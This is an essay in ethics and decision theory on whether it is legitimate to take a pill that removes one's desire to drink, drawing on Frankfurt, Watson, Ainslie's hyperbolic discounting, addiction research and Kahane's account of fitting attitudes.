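# The "Quit Drinking" Pill: When Is It Legitimate to Change One's Own Motives?

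## The pill, and what it would change

The "quit drinking" pill is a thought experiment about deliberately changing one's own motives. A woman drinks wine most evenings, usually two or three glasses, though she has thought for years that she should stop. Her doctor offers her a pill that would take away her wish to drink, and she has to decide whether to take it.

Her problem belongs to ethics and to decision theory, the study of how a person should choose given their aims and beliefs. Decision theorists usually treat the aims as fixed and ask how best to achieve them. But the pill would change one of her aims, so it is unclear what she should base her choice on. Should she go by what she wants tonight? If she would be glad next month that she took the pill, is that any reason to take it, given that the pill would have helped make her glad?

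People often change their own motives in small ways. The psychiatrist Alexander (2020) wrote in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* that he had done so that same day. He had an urge to go back to bed, disliked having it, and took caffeine so that he would want to write instead. The economist Kling replied in *Scott Alexander on human decision-making* with a case close to the drinker's. Someone wakes with a hangover and resolves never to get drunk again, but at the next party the preference for another drink is stronger than the resolution. Kling saw no simple answer to whether that person should seek treatment to get rid of the preference.

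### One month, one kind of decision

Drugs like Ozempic, best known for weight loss, reportedly suppress the urge to gamble as well as the urge to drink (Jesudason, 2026, *Appetite apocalypse*). The imaginary pill affects only decisions about drinking and leaves her beliefs and other desires alone. She still knows what a good Rioja tastes like, and she still likes the friends she meets at the pub. One dose lasts a month. She knows all this about the pill, and nobody is pushing her to take it. When the month ends, her wish to drink comes back and she faces a renewal decision, whether to take another dose.

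Each of these features matters, which is easiest to see by altering one and holding the rest still.

If the effect were permanent, she would never again feel the pull of a drink, so she could never compare the two conditions after taking the pill, and she would never have to decide whether to renew it. A month's dose allows that comparison, but each time it wears off, she might want to drink again and decide not to take another.

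Suppose instead that the pill had a wider scope, affecting more kinds of decision. *Self-modification, morality, and drugs*, a forum post about allergies, compares two ways of treating hay fever. A sufferer will happily take a drug that quiets the body's response to pollen, but wouldn't shut down the whole immune system for the same relief, because it also responds to real dangers. A pill that removed every desire for pleasure would stop the drinking in the same overly broad way. *The desire machine* (Forrester, 2024) examines the extreme case, a device that alters all of a person's desires until they match the world exactly as it is. She then has everything she wants, but she also becomes apathetic, and most people's intuition is that the machine has not made her life better.

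The stakes are separate from the scope of the change. If a woman drinks two glasses a night, a mistaken dose means a month of slightly duller evenings. If she buys wine for a living, she could lose her job. If she drinks enough to threaten her liver, refusing the pill is more dangerous than taking it, so high stakes are not automatically a reason to leave one's motives alone. A narrow change can also have high stakes. A pill that affected only the decision whether to have a child could still change the rest of her life.

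People already make changes of that size without pills. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* gives the example of new parents, some of whom go from being fairly indifferent to raising a child to valuing it above almost everything else. Emigrants' values tend to shift towards those of the country they move to. These changes are far-reaching and hard to undo, yet few people think that parents or emigrants have done something illegitimate. So if taking a pill is wrong, the reason can't just be that it changes what the person wants.

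### Wanting a drink, and wanting not to want one

The usual terms for the drinker's state of mind come from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who built a theory of free will on them in 1971 (*Freedom as Satisfaction?*, 2004). A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a drink. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wishing not to want a drink. Frankfurt also identified a kind of second-order desire called a second-order volition, which the philosopher Sider defines in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* as wanting something to be your will, where your will is the desire that actually moves you.

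*Frankfurt's Theory* retells Frankfurt's own example of why the difference matters. A psychologist who treats drug addicts might want to feel the desire for the drug, so that she can understand her patients, but have no wish to take it. She has a second-order desire to crave the drug but no second-order volition to act on the craving. The drinker has both sorts of attitude. She would like to be rid of her desire for wine, and she would like her wish to stay sober to be the one she acts on at seven o'clock. Some treatments could make her act on that wish without removing her desire for wine.

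Neither attitude settles whether she *endorses* a motive. From here on, endorsement means a person's considered approval of a motive that she has or would acquire. Kling's partygoer, with a headache at nine in the morning, certainly has a second-order desire, but it might not survive an afternoon of calm thought. Approval can also be lukewarm. In The Awl's *Frontiers of Medicine*, a heavy drinker expects to go on drinking at the same rate until something severe intervenes, speaks warmly of the first Manhattan of the evening, and would still like a pill to be available. This is weaker than the standard case, in which the woman has thought the matter through and disapproves of her wish for wine.

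When she pours the glass anyway, she acts against her own judgement of what is best. This is *akrasia*, Greek for lack of self-control, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on weakness of will.

The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Alexander was answering, doubts that there is any real conflict here. He argues that if an alcoholic would stop drinking at gunpoint, then he could have stopped all along and simply preferred to drink. By that test, the woman with the wine is doing what she prefers, and there is nothing for a pill to fix. Alexander replies that the same test would misclassify an itch. He once had a form of shingles that made him itch furiously, and he would have sat on his hands at gunpoint, but nobody would conclude that he simply preferred to scratch. He calls preferences that a person endorses "goals" and those the person would rather not have "urges". The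 gun test shows that a strong enough goal can override an urge, but it doesn't show that the woman endorses the urge, which is what matters for the pill.

Caplan's test does get something right, though, because the woman in the standard case can resist. Her wish for wine is strong and unwelcome, but it doesn't take away her control as a seizure would. Even for addiction proper, Pickard's *Craving for drugs* argues against the picture of craving as an irresistible force. She had not wholly lost the ability to refuse a drink, so the pill gives her a different power, one that people ordinarily lack. As IAI's *Are Addicts Truly Powerless?* points out, nobody can drop a craving just by deciding that life would be better without it, whether it is a mild craving for meat or an alcoholic's craving for drink.

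### Four pills for the same glass

The pill described so far removes a desire. Three other pills might keep her just as sober but would affect her in quite different ways. We can compare them by imagining her at a wedding, where a waiter offers her champagne.

With the standard pill, she passes up a drink as she would pass up bread when she isn't hungry. Something like this seems possible. According to an article in the London Review of Books, the doctor Olivier Ameisen, who treated his own alcoholism with high doses of the drug baclofen, reported feeling indifferent as he sat in a restaurant while people around him drank.

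A second pill adds an aversion, so that the smell of the champagne turns her stomach. Her old wish may still be there, outweighed by disgust. The disgust doesn't depend on her reasons, so even if she judges that one sip for the toast would be harmless and kind to the bride, she will have trouble getting it down. A pill might instead add a pleasant motive, such as a keen taste for elderflower cordial, so that she asks the waiter for that. Both pills give her a motive she didn't have before, while the standard pill only takes one away.

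A third pill strengthens her resolve. She wants the champagne as much as ever but turns it down. This satisfies her second-order volition but not her second-order desire, since she wanted to stop wanting champagne and still wants it. The pill also works only if she already has a resolution, which the philosopher Richard Holton defines as an intention to stick to a course of action in the face of temptation. *What in the world is weakness of will?* describes a smoker who sincerely admits that smoking isn't best for her but has never planned to quit. The smoker is akratic, but she has no resolution for the pill to strengthen.

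Alexander's example shows how similar removal and resolve are and where they differ. He imagines a man whose wish to stay sober has a strength of 100, whose wish to drink has a strength of 200, and who always acts on the stronger wish. The drug naltrexone takes 20 off his wish to drink. Joining Alcoholics Anonymous, where his standing among new friends depends on his staying sober, adds 20 to his wish to stay sober. He still drinks, at 180 against 120. Therapy, a threat from his boss, a $20,000 deposit that he forfeits if he drinks and a book about willpower raise his wish to stay sober to 190, and he stops. Then a friend dies and he drifts away from the meetings. His wish to stay sober is now 170 and his wish to drink is 200, so he starts drinking again.

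The numbers are invented, and Alexander doesn't offer the model as literally true. In the model, taking 20 off the urge has the same effect as adding 20 to the goal, and that may be enough to predict whether the man drinks tonight. But it is a poor guide to what his evening is like. With the goal at 190 and the urge at 180, he spends the evening fighting the urge, whereas with the goal at 100 and no urge, he spends it talking to his friends.

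The fourth pill changes her judgement that drink is good. She has always granted that wine has something going for it, even while thinking that on balance she should stop. After taking the pill, she sees nothing good in wine. Bovens (2021), in *Self-Management*, draws a similar distinction in the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes. In some versions the fox changes his tastes and in others his beliefs, and these are different strategies that raise different puzzles. The fourth pill has two drawbacks. It might not work, because she already drinks despite judging that she shouldn't, so a harsher judgement could leave her drinking as before and more ashamed. It also interferes with the faculty she used to decide to take a pill. The other three don't directly change her judgement, so she can still use it to check on them.

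### Learning something, and simply wanting something else

People's wants also change for ordinary reasons. Suppose a blood test shows that her liver is in trouble, and her evening glass of wine loses much of its appeal. She still wants to stay healthy, as she did before the test, but she has learned what wine is doing to her. If the laboratory then says it mixed up the samples, her old preference can come straight back. This is an information-driven change, because the new fact justifies the new preference given what she already wanted.

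The pill stops her from wanting the glass at seven o'clock without teaching her any new fact, so the change doesn't depend on a finding that a laboratory could later retract. This is a fundamental preference change, a change in what a person wants for its own sake.

They differ in how the new preference fits with the rest of her mind, and asking whether she received new information isn't enough to tell them apart. A sociable man who reads that his brother has died may lose all interest in company. The news gave him no reason to think parties were a worse way of getting what he wanted. He changed because of the shock, and the change is as fundamental as one caused by a pill.

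Some economists would deny that any of this is fundamental. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable tastes can explain nearly everything that looks like a change of taste, including addiction. On their account, the heroin user always wants euphoria, but past use makes it harder to produce, so he takes more heroin. Some anti-drinking pills could be explained the same way. If a pill only stopped alcohol from giving the drinker pleasure, she would want pleasure as much as before, learn that wine no longer provided it, and lose interest. With the standard pill, she would know that wine tasted as good as ever and still not want it.

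A pill that leaves the drinker's beliefs and other desires alone may not stop her wanting wine. Perhaps she wants it only because she wants to stop worrying about work and believes, correctly, that two glasses will do it. The pill would then leave her whole reason for drinking in place. It can remove only the part of her desire for wine that doesn't depend on her other desires and beliefs. That part accounts for most of the desire in the standard case, but it may not in many real ones.

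### Three questions inside "legitimate"

To ask whether taking the pill is legitimate is to ask several things at once, and they can have different answers.

One question is whether taking the pill is morally permissible. That depends on what the drinker owes to other people and perhaps to herself. The answer looks easy in the standard case, since she is an adult making a private choice that harms nobody. Kling also asked whether somebody else should nudge the drinker towards treatment, or do more than nudge. That is much harder, and it is a different problem, because that person would be trying to change someone else's motives.

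Another question is whether taking the pill is rational, that is, whether it makes sense given her aims and beliefs. Many permissible choices aren't rational. The wine buyer who loves her job and takes the pill on a whim wrongs no one, but she acts foolishly. A choice can also be rational but impermissible. If pity for the inmates is getting in the way of a prison guard's promotion, a pill that removes the pity may serve his aims very well, but he still shouldn't take it.

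The last question is whether she can trust the judgement she will have afterwards. Suppose that taking the first dose was both permissible and rational. On the thirtieth day the doctor asks how it went, and she says honestly that she hasn't missed the wine. But the pill stops her missing it, so she would have said this whether or not wine had been a good part of her life. That part of her report is therefore very weak evidence. She also says that she has slept better and stopped quarrelling with her husband. This part is more reliable, because the pill didn't change her beliefs and she can count quarrels as well as anyone. But she can't easily weigh the quarrels against the wine while the pill is suppressing her desire for it. If the doctor asks again a day later, that desire will have returned, and it may change her answer.

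## Judging the pill by the desires a person endorses

The simplest defence of the pill is that the drinker wants her desire for wine gone. On this view, a change of motive is legitimate when it brings what a person wants into line with what she endorses. The doctor doesn't need to judge whether wine is good for people, because the drinker's own opinion decides the matter.

The view also distinguishes the "quit drinking" pill from a hypothetical one that would stop her minding that she drinks. Both pills would end her inner conflict, but the second would do so in favour of the desire she disapproves of, and she could reasonably call that giving in. Anyone who judged the pills only by how contented she was afterwards would have to rate them equally.

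### Frankfurt's addicts

The best-known version of this idea is Frankfurt's. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he argued that having second-order volitions is what makes someone a person. He illustrated this with drug addicts who all have the same physical addiction, cannot resist it, and differ only in their attitude to it.

The unwilling addict hates his craving and always fights it in vain. He wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to determine what he does. Frankfurt thinks that by siding with this desire, the addict makes it more truly his own and withdraws from the craving. The addict can therefore sensibly say that the craving is a force other than his own, even though it is literally his desire. The pill would remove the craving he has disowned and so give him the will he wants.

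The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. If his craving began to fade, or if someone secretly gave him the pill, he would try to restore the craving. The pill would leave him with a will he doesn't want, as addiction does to the unwilling addict.

Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton. Animals and very young children are wantons, and perhaps some adults are too. A wanton addict may feel torn between wanting the drug and wanting to refrain, and he may plan cleverly to get it, but he doesn't care which desire wins. The pill might greatly improve his health, but it couldn't give him the will he wants, because he has no view about what his will should be. If his family had to decide whether he should take it, they would have to consider his welfare, because he endorses neither desire.

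The drinker most resembles the unwilling addict, though she can resist her desire and he can't. Strictly speaking, Frankfurt's theory implies that the pill doesn't make her will free. He holds that a person's will is free only if, for any of her desires, she could either make it her will or make some other desire her will instead. While the dose lasts, the drinker has no desire for wine that she could act on. But Frankfurt also thinks that people can act freely without having a free will. The willing addict's craving would move him whether he liked it or not, yet he takes the drug freely because the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by. Likewise, the drinker gives up the ability to want wine for a month, but she stays sober freely because she is acting on the desire she wants to act on.

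### Would she press the button?

To help see how a person regards one of her desires, we can ask whether she would press a button that deletes it and changes nothing else. A woman who wants peace on earth wouldn't delete that desire, because the wars would go on and she would just stop minding them. A woman who hates her craving for heroin would press the button and consider the problem solved. Someone who would gladly delete a desire sees it as an obstacle, and the thing she desires isn't one of her aims.

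The philosopher Gary Watson argued in *Free Agency* (1975) that an unsatisfied desire can be unpleasant enough to give a person a reason to get rid of it. She can satisfy it, or she can try tranquillisers or a cold shower. If she craves wine but a cold shower would do just as well, she wants relief and doesn't much care about the wine.

Few drinkers would be that indifferent, though, and Watson's examples show why the word "gladly" matters. He imagines a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and so sees no loss in going without sex. A celibate who has decided that abstinence will give him the most fulfilling life still sees something good in sex and knows he is giving it up. The drinker is more like the celibate if she enjoys a bottle of Rioja with her friends. Watson adds that people value some activities only because they have the appetite for them, so losing the appetite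 can itself be a loss. Few of us, for example, would want to stop feeling hungry and live on tasteless capsules. So even if the drinker is right to press the button, she could still lose something worth having.

A refusal to press the button is harder to interpret. Someone who hates his own procrastination may avoid every technique for curing it because he is afraid that one of them would work. In that case, the unwanted urge itself stops him from getting rid of it. The drinker's answer may also change during the day, so that she would press the button at nine in the morning but might not at the bar that evening.

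### Why she changes her mind at the bar

Ainslie and Monterosso, in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, trace such reversals to the way people discount rewards that they have to wait for. They use a formula from the psychologist James Mazur:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here V is the reward's value to the person now, A is its value with no delay, D is the delay, and k measures the person's impatience. The curve is a hyperbola, so value falls steeply at first and more gently as the delay grows.

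Let k be 1 per day. A drink is worth 10, and a clear morning, which comes one day after the drink, is worth 18. At the bar, the drink is immediate, so its value is 10 / (1 + 0) = 10. The clear morning is a day away, so its value is 18 / (1 + 1) = 9, and she drinks. A day earlier, the drink was one day away and worth 10 / 2 = 5, while the morning was two days away and worth 18 / 3 = 6, so she planned to stay sober. The two values are equal, at 8 each, a quarter of a day before the drink. If she pours her first glass at seven in the evening, she prefers the clear morning until one in the afternoon and the drink from then on.

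She learns nothing new between noon and seven, and her tastes needn't change either. Economists usually assume an exponential curve instead, on which each day of waiting reduces the value by the same proportion. If each day halves it, the drink is worth more than the morning both at the bar, by 10 to 9, and the day before, by 5 to 4.5. Such a person would never have planned to stay sober. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Breakdown of Will*, a review of Ainslie's book on the subject, gives this as one reason why standard utility theory seems to have no role for the will.

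The evidence for hyperbolic curves is good. Ainslie and Monterosso cite an experiment in which more than nine in ten participants switched from a smaller, earlier sum to a larger, later one when both were delayed further. Other experiments found the same switch with food and with relief from an unpleasant noise, and animals show it too, so human culture can't be the whole cause. *Delayed Reward Discounting in Alcohol Abuse* summarises two laboratory studies in which heavy social drinkers and problem drinkers discounted delayed money more steeply than light drinkers did. The money was hypothetical, and comparing groups of drinkers can't show whether impatience leads people to drink or drinking makes them impatient.

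The formula doesn't determine which preference should count. Ainslie and Monterosso consider two standards. One is consistency, on which a rational person doesn't undergo temporary changes of preference. This standard doesn't favour the "quit drinking" pill over one that strengthens the desire to drink. Cutting the drink's value from 10 to 8 would make the drinker consistent, because she would prefer the clear morning at every distance. Doubling it to 20 would make her just as consistent, but she would always prefer the drink.

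The other standard is what she would choose from furthest away, and that does favour the pill. When both rewards are months off, the one-day gap between them hardly matters, so she is in effect comparing 10 with 18. That is a fair reason to trust the long view, but people who plan from a distance can be too severe. Ainslie and Monterosso themselves think that willpower can turn into overcontrol, which is far from rational. A woman with a drinking problem could have exactly the same pair of curves as a woman who draws up joyless plans every morning and sensibly drops them every evening.

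The drinker's judgement may change along with her desire. *Addiction and autonomy* (Henden, 2023) describes Neil Levy's theory that an addict judges it best to abstain when the chance to use a drug is some way off, but judges it best to use as the chance comes closer. If the drinker is like this, then at seven o'clock she doesn't think she is doing anything wrong. Watson noticed the same shift and suggested discounting judgements that a desire has temporarily influenced, because the person will regret that influence when she looks back calmly. That seems right for many evenings at the bar, but it assumes that she judges better when she is calm, and she might ask why that is so.

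### Does the second-order desire need backing too?

The endorsement view has a similar problem even if she never changes her mind. She wants wine, and she also wants not to want it. Both desires are hers, so a defender of the view must explain why the second has any authority over the first.

Watson put this objection to Frankfurt. He argued that second-order volitions are only desires, and that a person could be a wanton about them, having several and not caring which won. Adding them to her conflict would just increase the number of competing desires. She could appeal to a third-order desire, a wish to want not to want wine, but that would need support from a fourth-order desire, and so on without end.

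Frankfurt had anticipated the regress and replied that a person can stop it by committing herself decisively. If she wants, without reservation or conflict, to act on her wish to stay sober, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and she can properly insist that the question of whether she wants to want this does not arise.

Watson called this arbitrary, and he seems to be right. Her decisiveness shows that she has stopped questioning, but people stop for bad reasons as well as good ones. Frankfurt himself allowed that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake. So a second-order volition can fall short of endorsement, and it is not enough to justify taking the pill.

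Watson replaced the hierarchy of desires with a distinction between wanting something and valuing it, which involves judging it good. A person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, make for a good and defensible life. On his account, people usually begin by asking what is worth doing, not by inspecting their desires. The drinker thinks about how she would like to spend her evenings, decides she would rather be awake enough to read or talk to her husband, and for that reason wants to be rid of her desire for wine. This second-order desire is as well founded as her view about her evenings, and a third-order desire couldn't make it any better founded.

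This makes the view more plausible, and it gives her something useful to check before she takes the pill. She can ask whether her objections to wine are good ones, which will help her more than asking whether she really wants to want wine. She can also question the values she uses to answer. Watson replies that nobody can question all her values at once, because she needs some of them to judge the others. So her questioning will end somewhere, though not necessarily in a sensible place.

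### When the wish to quit is the alien one

A gay man who grew up believing that homosexuality is wrong might be disgusted by his attraction to a friend and desperately want to be rid of it. Like the woman who hates her craving for heroin, he has an unwelcome first-order desire and a second-order desire to lose it. He would press the button without hesitating. Yet it is hard to believe that the button would free his true self from something alien, because if any part of him is alien, it seems to be the disgust.

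Correcting each person's beliefs would affect the two cases differently. If he stopped believing that homosexuality was wrong, he would no longer object to his attraction, because his underlying wish was to do the right thing. The heroin user's wish also rests on beliefs. She believes, correctly, that heroin is wrecking her health and crowding out other things she cares about.

The drinker can examine her own wish to quit in the same way. If she wants to stop because she fears for her liver, she can check with a blood test whether the fear is justified. If she wants to stop because her mother thought that respectable women didn't drink, she has to ask herself whether she agrees. Watson describes people who were raised with a strong aversion to divorce and still feel it after they no longer see any justification for staying married. A wish to quit can persist like this too. But a wish that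 began with her mother may also be sound, so she can't judge it by its origin alone.

Other people's impressions of who she "really" is don't help much either. *Addiction, Identity, Morality* reports experiments in which a total of 3,620 participants read short stories about people who took drugs. American participants judged that someone who became addicted was closer to "a completely different person" than to the same one. According to the paper, this was mainly because they thought that the person's moral character had got worse and that he had departed from a good true self. So a friend who says the drinking "isn't really her" may partly be saying that the drinking is bad.

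Caplan, whose gun test came up earlier, doubts that the drinker sincerely wishes to quit. *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* quotes his example of a man who loses his wife and children because he drinks. Even if the man prefers alcohol to his family, he won't admit it, because people pity a drunk who calls himself a fool but are horrified by one who has no regrets. So he says he wants to change and goes on drinking. The essay replies that people also struggle with their urges when they have nobody to impress. Its author had secretly tried techniques against procrastination, and dieters don't generally start eating cupcakes as soon as they are alone. So a woman who took the pill in secret would give good evidence that she meant it, though she might have absorbed other people's disapproval so thoroughly that it influenced her even without an audience.

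The essay's more interesting claim is that the two sides barely disagree about the facts. Once Caplan's side allows that the man may have fooled himself as well as his neighbours, both sides accept that he consciously wants to stop and that some less conscious part of his mind keeps him drinking. They differ only over which of these to call his real preference. The essay chooses the conscious desire because conscious minds can reason and have moral views. But the gay man's conscious moral views were what made him miserable, so calling a preference "real" doesn't tell us whether it should override the other.

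### If the craving is an ordinary appetite

Foddy and Savulescu (2010), in *A Liberal Account of Addiction*, distrust what addicts say, for a reason like Caplan's. They claim that we don't know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying his addictive desires, or whether he acts autonomously when he takes drugs, and that addictive desires are just strong, regular appetites. Savulescu, in *The Fiction of Affliction in Addiction* (2010), points out that people become addicted to sugar, gambling and the internet as well as to heroin, and argues that imprudence is part of the human condition, not a disease. On this account, an addict who says he takes drugs against his will may be giving the only explanation for which other people would forgive him.

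If the liberal account is right, nobody can dismiss the drinker's desire for wine as a symptom. But people have many ordinary appetites that they don't endorse. *The Addict in Us all* agrees that addicts have desires of a kind that everyone has, and traces them to a brain system that evolved to produce desires independently of what a person judges to be good. Such desires can persist even when she thinks their object is worthless or harmful. So the liberal account rules out one argument for the pill, that an addictive desire is a disease and therefore doesn't count, but not the argument from endorsement.

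That argument doesn't require any loss of control, either. In *Savulescu and Foddy*, a University at Buffalo comment thread on the liberal account, the philosopher Stephen Kershnar imagines a disciplined Spartan who craves heroin as badly as any addict but never takes it. Whether or not the Spartan counts as addicted, which was Kershnar's question, he might well want the craving gone, and a pill would spare him a lifetime of resisting it.

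*Pleasure and Addiction* (Kennett, Matthews and Snoek, 2013) drew on interviews with 69 addicted people, which make it hard to believe that addicts only repeat what others want to hear. If stigma dictated their answers, they should have played down how much they enjoyed drugs, but they talked about it quite openly. They usually valued the pleasure but not the addicted life, and they described the pleasure fading over time while they increasingly resented what the drug did to the rest of their lives. Shame may still have shaped some of their answers.

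One interviewee told Kennett and colleagues, "I love using. I just don't like the shit that comes with it," and would have carried on if it had been possible to use drugs successfully. This person objected to the consequences of the desire, not to the desire itself, and would be better suited by a pill that made the drug harmless than by one that took away the craving. The drinker could ask herself whether she would still want to quit if somebody invented a wine that left her head clear and her liver unharmed. If she wouldn't, she disapproves only of the damage. She may still have good reason to take the pill, since no such wine exists, but she would be giving up something she likes to avoid that damage.

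Endorsement can also go wrong in the opposite direction, when a person approves of drinking because of what drink has done to her. Henden thinks Foddy and Savulescu are probably right that many addicts take drugs willingly. He cites a US government estimate that 21.1 million people needed treatment for substance use in 2006 but weren't receiving it, and that only 4.5 per cent of them felt they needed it. But he denies that willingness makes their choice fully autonomous. Many addicts have trouble regulating their emotions, and he argues that over time this can change what they value, until the drug's effect on their feelings becomes central to their idea of a good life.

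Henden is writing about severe addiction, which goes well beyond two glasses a night, but his argument still poses a problem for the endorsement view. On that view, a contented alcoholic should keep his craving even if he came to approve of it through years of drinking.

### What a better-informed self would endorse

A defender of the view can answer most of these cases by asking what the person would endorse if she were in a better position to judge. The drinker would know all the facts about alcohol and her liver, remember her recent evenings accurately, be well rested, and feel no need to impress anyone. If she would still want the desire gone, the pill is legitimate. Under the same conditions, the gay man would no longer want to lose his attraction, and the heroin user would still want to lose her craving. People already reason this way when they ask how a quarrel would look to them if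 they weren't so tired.

It is hard to say who this better-informed woman is. More facts can correct her mistakes about means. She may learn, for instance, that the wine has been keeping her awake rather than helping her sleep. But she may also find it hard to weigh an hour of easy talk with friends against an alert morning, and she can't learn how to do that from facts about wine. If she can't work out what to want for its own sake from what she knows now, it isn't clear why she could if she knew everything.

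The order in which she learns things might matter too. Suppose one version of her spends the spring at a vineyard and the autumn on a liver ward, and another does the reverse. They end up knowing the same facts but may still disagree about the pill, because what each saw first affected how she interpreted the rest.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as a better position. Requiring calm, which sounds obvious, favours the wish to quit, because at nine in the morning she can barely recall the pleasure of the first glass. It is unclear whether her idealised self should judge then or at seven in the evening, with the bottle open. If the choice rests on her present standards, any mistake in them goes uncorrected, and she may be as torn about them as she is about wine. If it rests on her idealised standards, the reasoning is circular, because she can't know what they are until she has fixed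 what idealising her involves. Requiring the improved woman to approve of the process that produced her doesn't help, because a pill that made people enthusiastic about taking it would meet that requirement.

Idealisation is still useful. If a woman's liver is failing, it is hard to think of a sensible way of improving her judgement that would leave her wanting to keep drinking. She can treat the agreement between different ways of idealising her as very strong advice, even though nobody has settled exactly which way is right. For a woman who drinks two glasses of wine a night, better-informed versions of her are more likely to disagree, with some taking the pill and others drinking only at weekends. She can listen to them as she would to sensible friends who disagree, but none of them has the authority to decide for her.

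## Whether a motive produced by a pill answers to reasons and belongs to the person

Suppose the drinker has thought it over and approves of losing her wish for wine. Two objections to the pill remain. One is that our attitudes ought to respond to how things are, whereas a pill changes them regardless. The other is that a motive produced by a pill isn't really hers. These are different objections, though people sometimes confuse them by calling drugged feelings "fake". For example, a man's lifelong jealousy may be entirely his own and still be a poor response to a faithful wife.

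### Fitting attitudes and useful ones

An attitude is fitting when its object merits it, and useful when it is worth having for some other reason. If someone offered a man a thousand pounds to be angry with a harmless stranger, his anger would be useful but not fitting.

Kahane (2011), in *Reasons to Feel, Reasons to Take Pills*, uses a distinction of this kind to examine drugs that lift the mood of people who aren't ill. A death gives us a reason to grieve, and an injustice gives us a reason to be indignant. He calls these affective reasons. They compete with hedonic reasons, which are reasons to feel good and avoid feeling bad, and with pragmatic ones, such as needing to get some work done. Grief hurts, so we always have a hedonic reason to feel less of it. Yet Kahane thinks few of us would approve of going on a nice holiday to prevent grief for someone we loved, even if it worked.

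Kahane concludes that affective reasons usually take priority, though perhaps not when the suffering is extreme. He then imagines a man who has lost his job and become increasingly unhappy. The man has good reason to take a mood-lifting drug if he feels worse than his situation warrants, but Kahane thinks taking it seems wrong if his unhappiness is in proportion. He also thinks that asking whether the man is "depressed" doesn't avoid the problem, because the diagnosis already involves a judgement about how the man ought to feel.

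A drug can also give someone a feeling that fits his situation but isn't a response to it. If a pill makes a man happy while things are going well for him, his happiness fits, but the pill would have made him just as happy if things were going badly. Kahane says that such a person merely conforms to his reasons and doesn't respond to them. He compares this with a true belief acquired by swallowing a pill, which wouldn't be justified.

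### A pill for trust

In his essay "Disenchantment" (in *Philosophers without Gods*, Antony, 2007), the philosopher David Owens imagines a drug that illustrates both problems. A person suspects a partner of being unfaithful because of a lingering glance at a party and a late return from work. The person can't easily tell whether the suspicion is reasonable, but a pill called Credon would remove it. Credon works only on intimate relationships, so anyone who takes it can still doubt a second-hand car salesman. Its makers warn that it has sometimes produced more trust than seems sensible.

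A woman who takes Credon trusts her partner just as much whether he is faithful or having an affair. Her trust gives her peace of mind either way, but it fits the facts only if he is faithful, and she can't tell whether he is. Credon also stops her from watching him at parties, so she is less likely to notice evidence of an affair.

Like Credon, the "quit drinking" pill is narrow and works whatever the facts are. But a suspicion, unlike a wish for wine, involves a belief, which can be true or false. The drinking pill also doesn't change the woman's beliefs, so she can still notice whatever she noticed before.

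Another drug in Owens's essay is closer to the drinking pill. Libermine removes possessiveness, so a woman who takes it may know about her partner's affair and not mind. She believes nothing false, but if betrayal merits hurt, the drug has removed a fitting response. So the drinking pill isn't acceptable merely because it leaves the drinker's beliefs unchanged. It also matters whether her wish for wine was a fitting response to anything.

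### What the wish for wine responds to

She may want wine just because she likes the taste. Kahane holds that affective reasons don't apply to physical pleasures, since nobody can sensibly criticise a man for not enjoying his meal. He is discussing pleasure, but the point extends naturally to desires based on it. If she wants wine only for its taste, the pill can't make her want less wine than she ought to.

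Her desire may also reflect a view that wine is worth having, perhaps because of what it adds to an evening with friends, and in that case it does fit its object. But there are far more good things than anyone could want, and a person who doesn't care for opera isn't making a mistake. Losing a fitting desire for wine therefore means giving up something good, but it is much less serious than losing fitting grief, which is a response a person ought to have.

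This helps distinguish the four pills described earlier, even if they all keep her equally sober. The aversion pill is useful, but the disgust it gives her doesn't fit its object, because the champagne is perfectly good. The pill that changes her judgement is worse, because it leaves her believing that there is nothing good about wine. The resolve pill strengthens a determination she already has reason for, and the standard pill removes a desire she was never required to have.

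A critic might still say that the drinker is sober because of a drug and not because of her reasons for staying sober. Kahane answers this kind of complaint with the example of a man who has seen overwhelming evidence for evolution but can't believe in it because of his upbringing. It may be better for him to take a pill that makes him believe it than to go on disbelieving, and in taking it he would be responding to the evidence, though indirectly. Similarly, the drinker sees good reasons to stop wanting wine, finds that her desire doesn't change, and takes a pill to change it. If her family had slipped the pill into her tea, she would not have been responding to those reasons by taking it.

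Kahane also argues that our undrugged feelings don't respond to reasons very well. He cites research suggesting that a person's usual mood depends heavily on innate factors and tends to return even after bereavement or severe disability. He grants that people don't adapt to everything, such as constant noise. But if most people grieve less than they think they ought to, it is unfair to reject a drug because the feelings it produces don't respond perfectly to reasons.

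The drinker's craving may also be unresponsive to reasons. If it comes at seven o'clock whether her day was good or bad, she can't learn anything about her day from it, and she loses no such information when the pill removes it. She could check this before the first dose by noting every evening for a few weeks how much she wanted wine and what had happened that day. If she wants it badly after days at the office and hardly at all on holiday, the craving may be a response to her work, which is worth thinking about before she takes the pill.

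### When the wish for a drink is a warning

The worry that a drug might hide such a sign has come up in the debate about stimulants. In Scientific American's *The Problem with Artificial Willpower*, the bioethicist Hazem Zohny discusses Torben Kjaersgaard's argument about Adderall and modafinil, which some healthy students take to work harder. The evidence that these so-called "smart pills" make healthy people think better is mixed. A survey of more than 50 experiments on Adderall and Ritalin found about as many null results as significant ones. Students who take these drugs say that studying becomes more interesting, and one compared the feeling to falling in love with the work.

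Kjaersgaard fears that this interest will hide a problem, because lack of motivation can be a symptom of having chosen the wrong degree or career. A student who treats the symptom may finish a course that she should have left. Zohny's own example is a man who drinks coffee to get through tedious data entry. By middle age, he has drunk several thousand cups and feels that he hasn't spent his life as he would have liked.

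The same could happen to the drinker. Perhaps she wants wine at seven because her job makes her miserable. If the pill removes the wish, she may lose her best clue that the job is the problem and stay in it for another ten years.

But in her case the wine resembles the data clerk's coffee more than the pill does. Two glasses a night may be what makes the job bearable. The pill takes away her wish for wine but not her worries. That could make for a miserable month, but it might also force her to think about the job. Similarly, a widow who drinks to get through her evenings is dulling a grief that fits her loss, which is what Kahane fears mood-lifting drugs will do. The pill could make it easier for her to grieve.

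So the pill hides the most from people whose only sign that something is wrong is their desire to drink. Some people don't realise they have had a bad day until they notice how much they want a drink. It would help them to find out why they want it before they take the pill.

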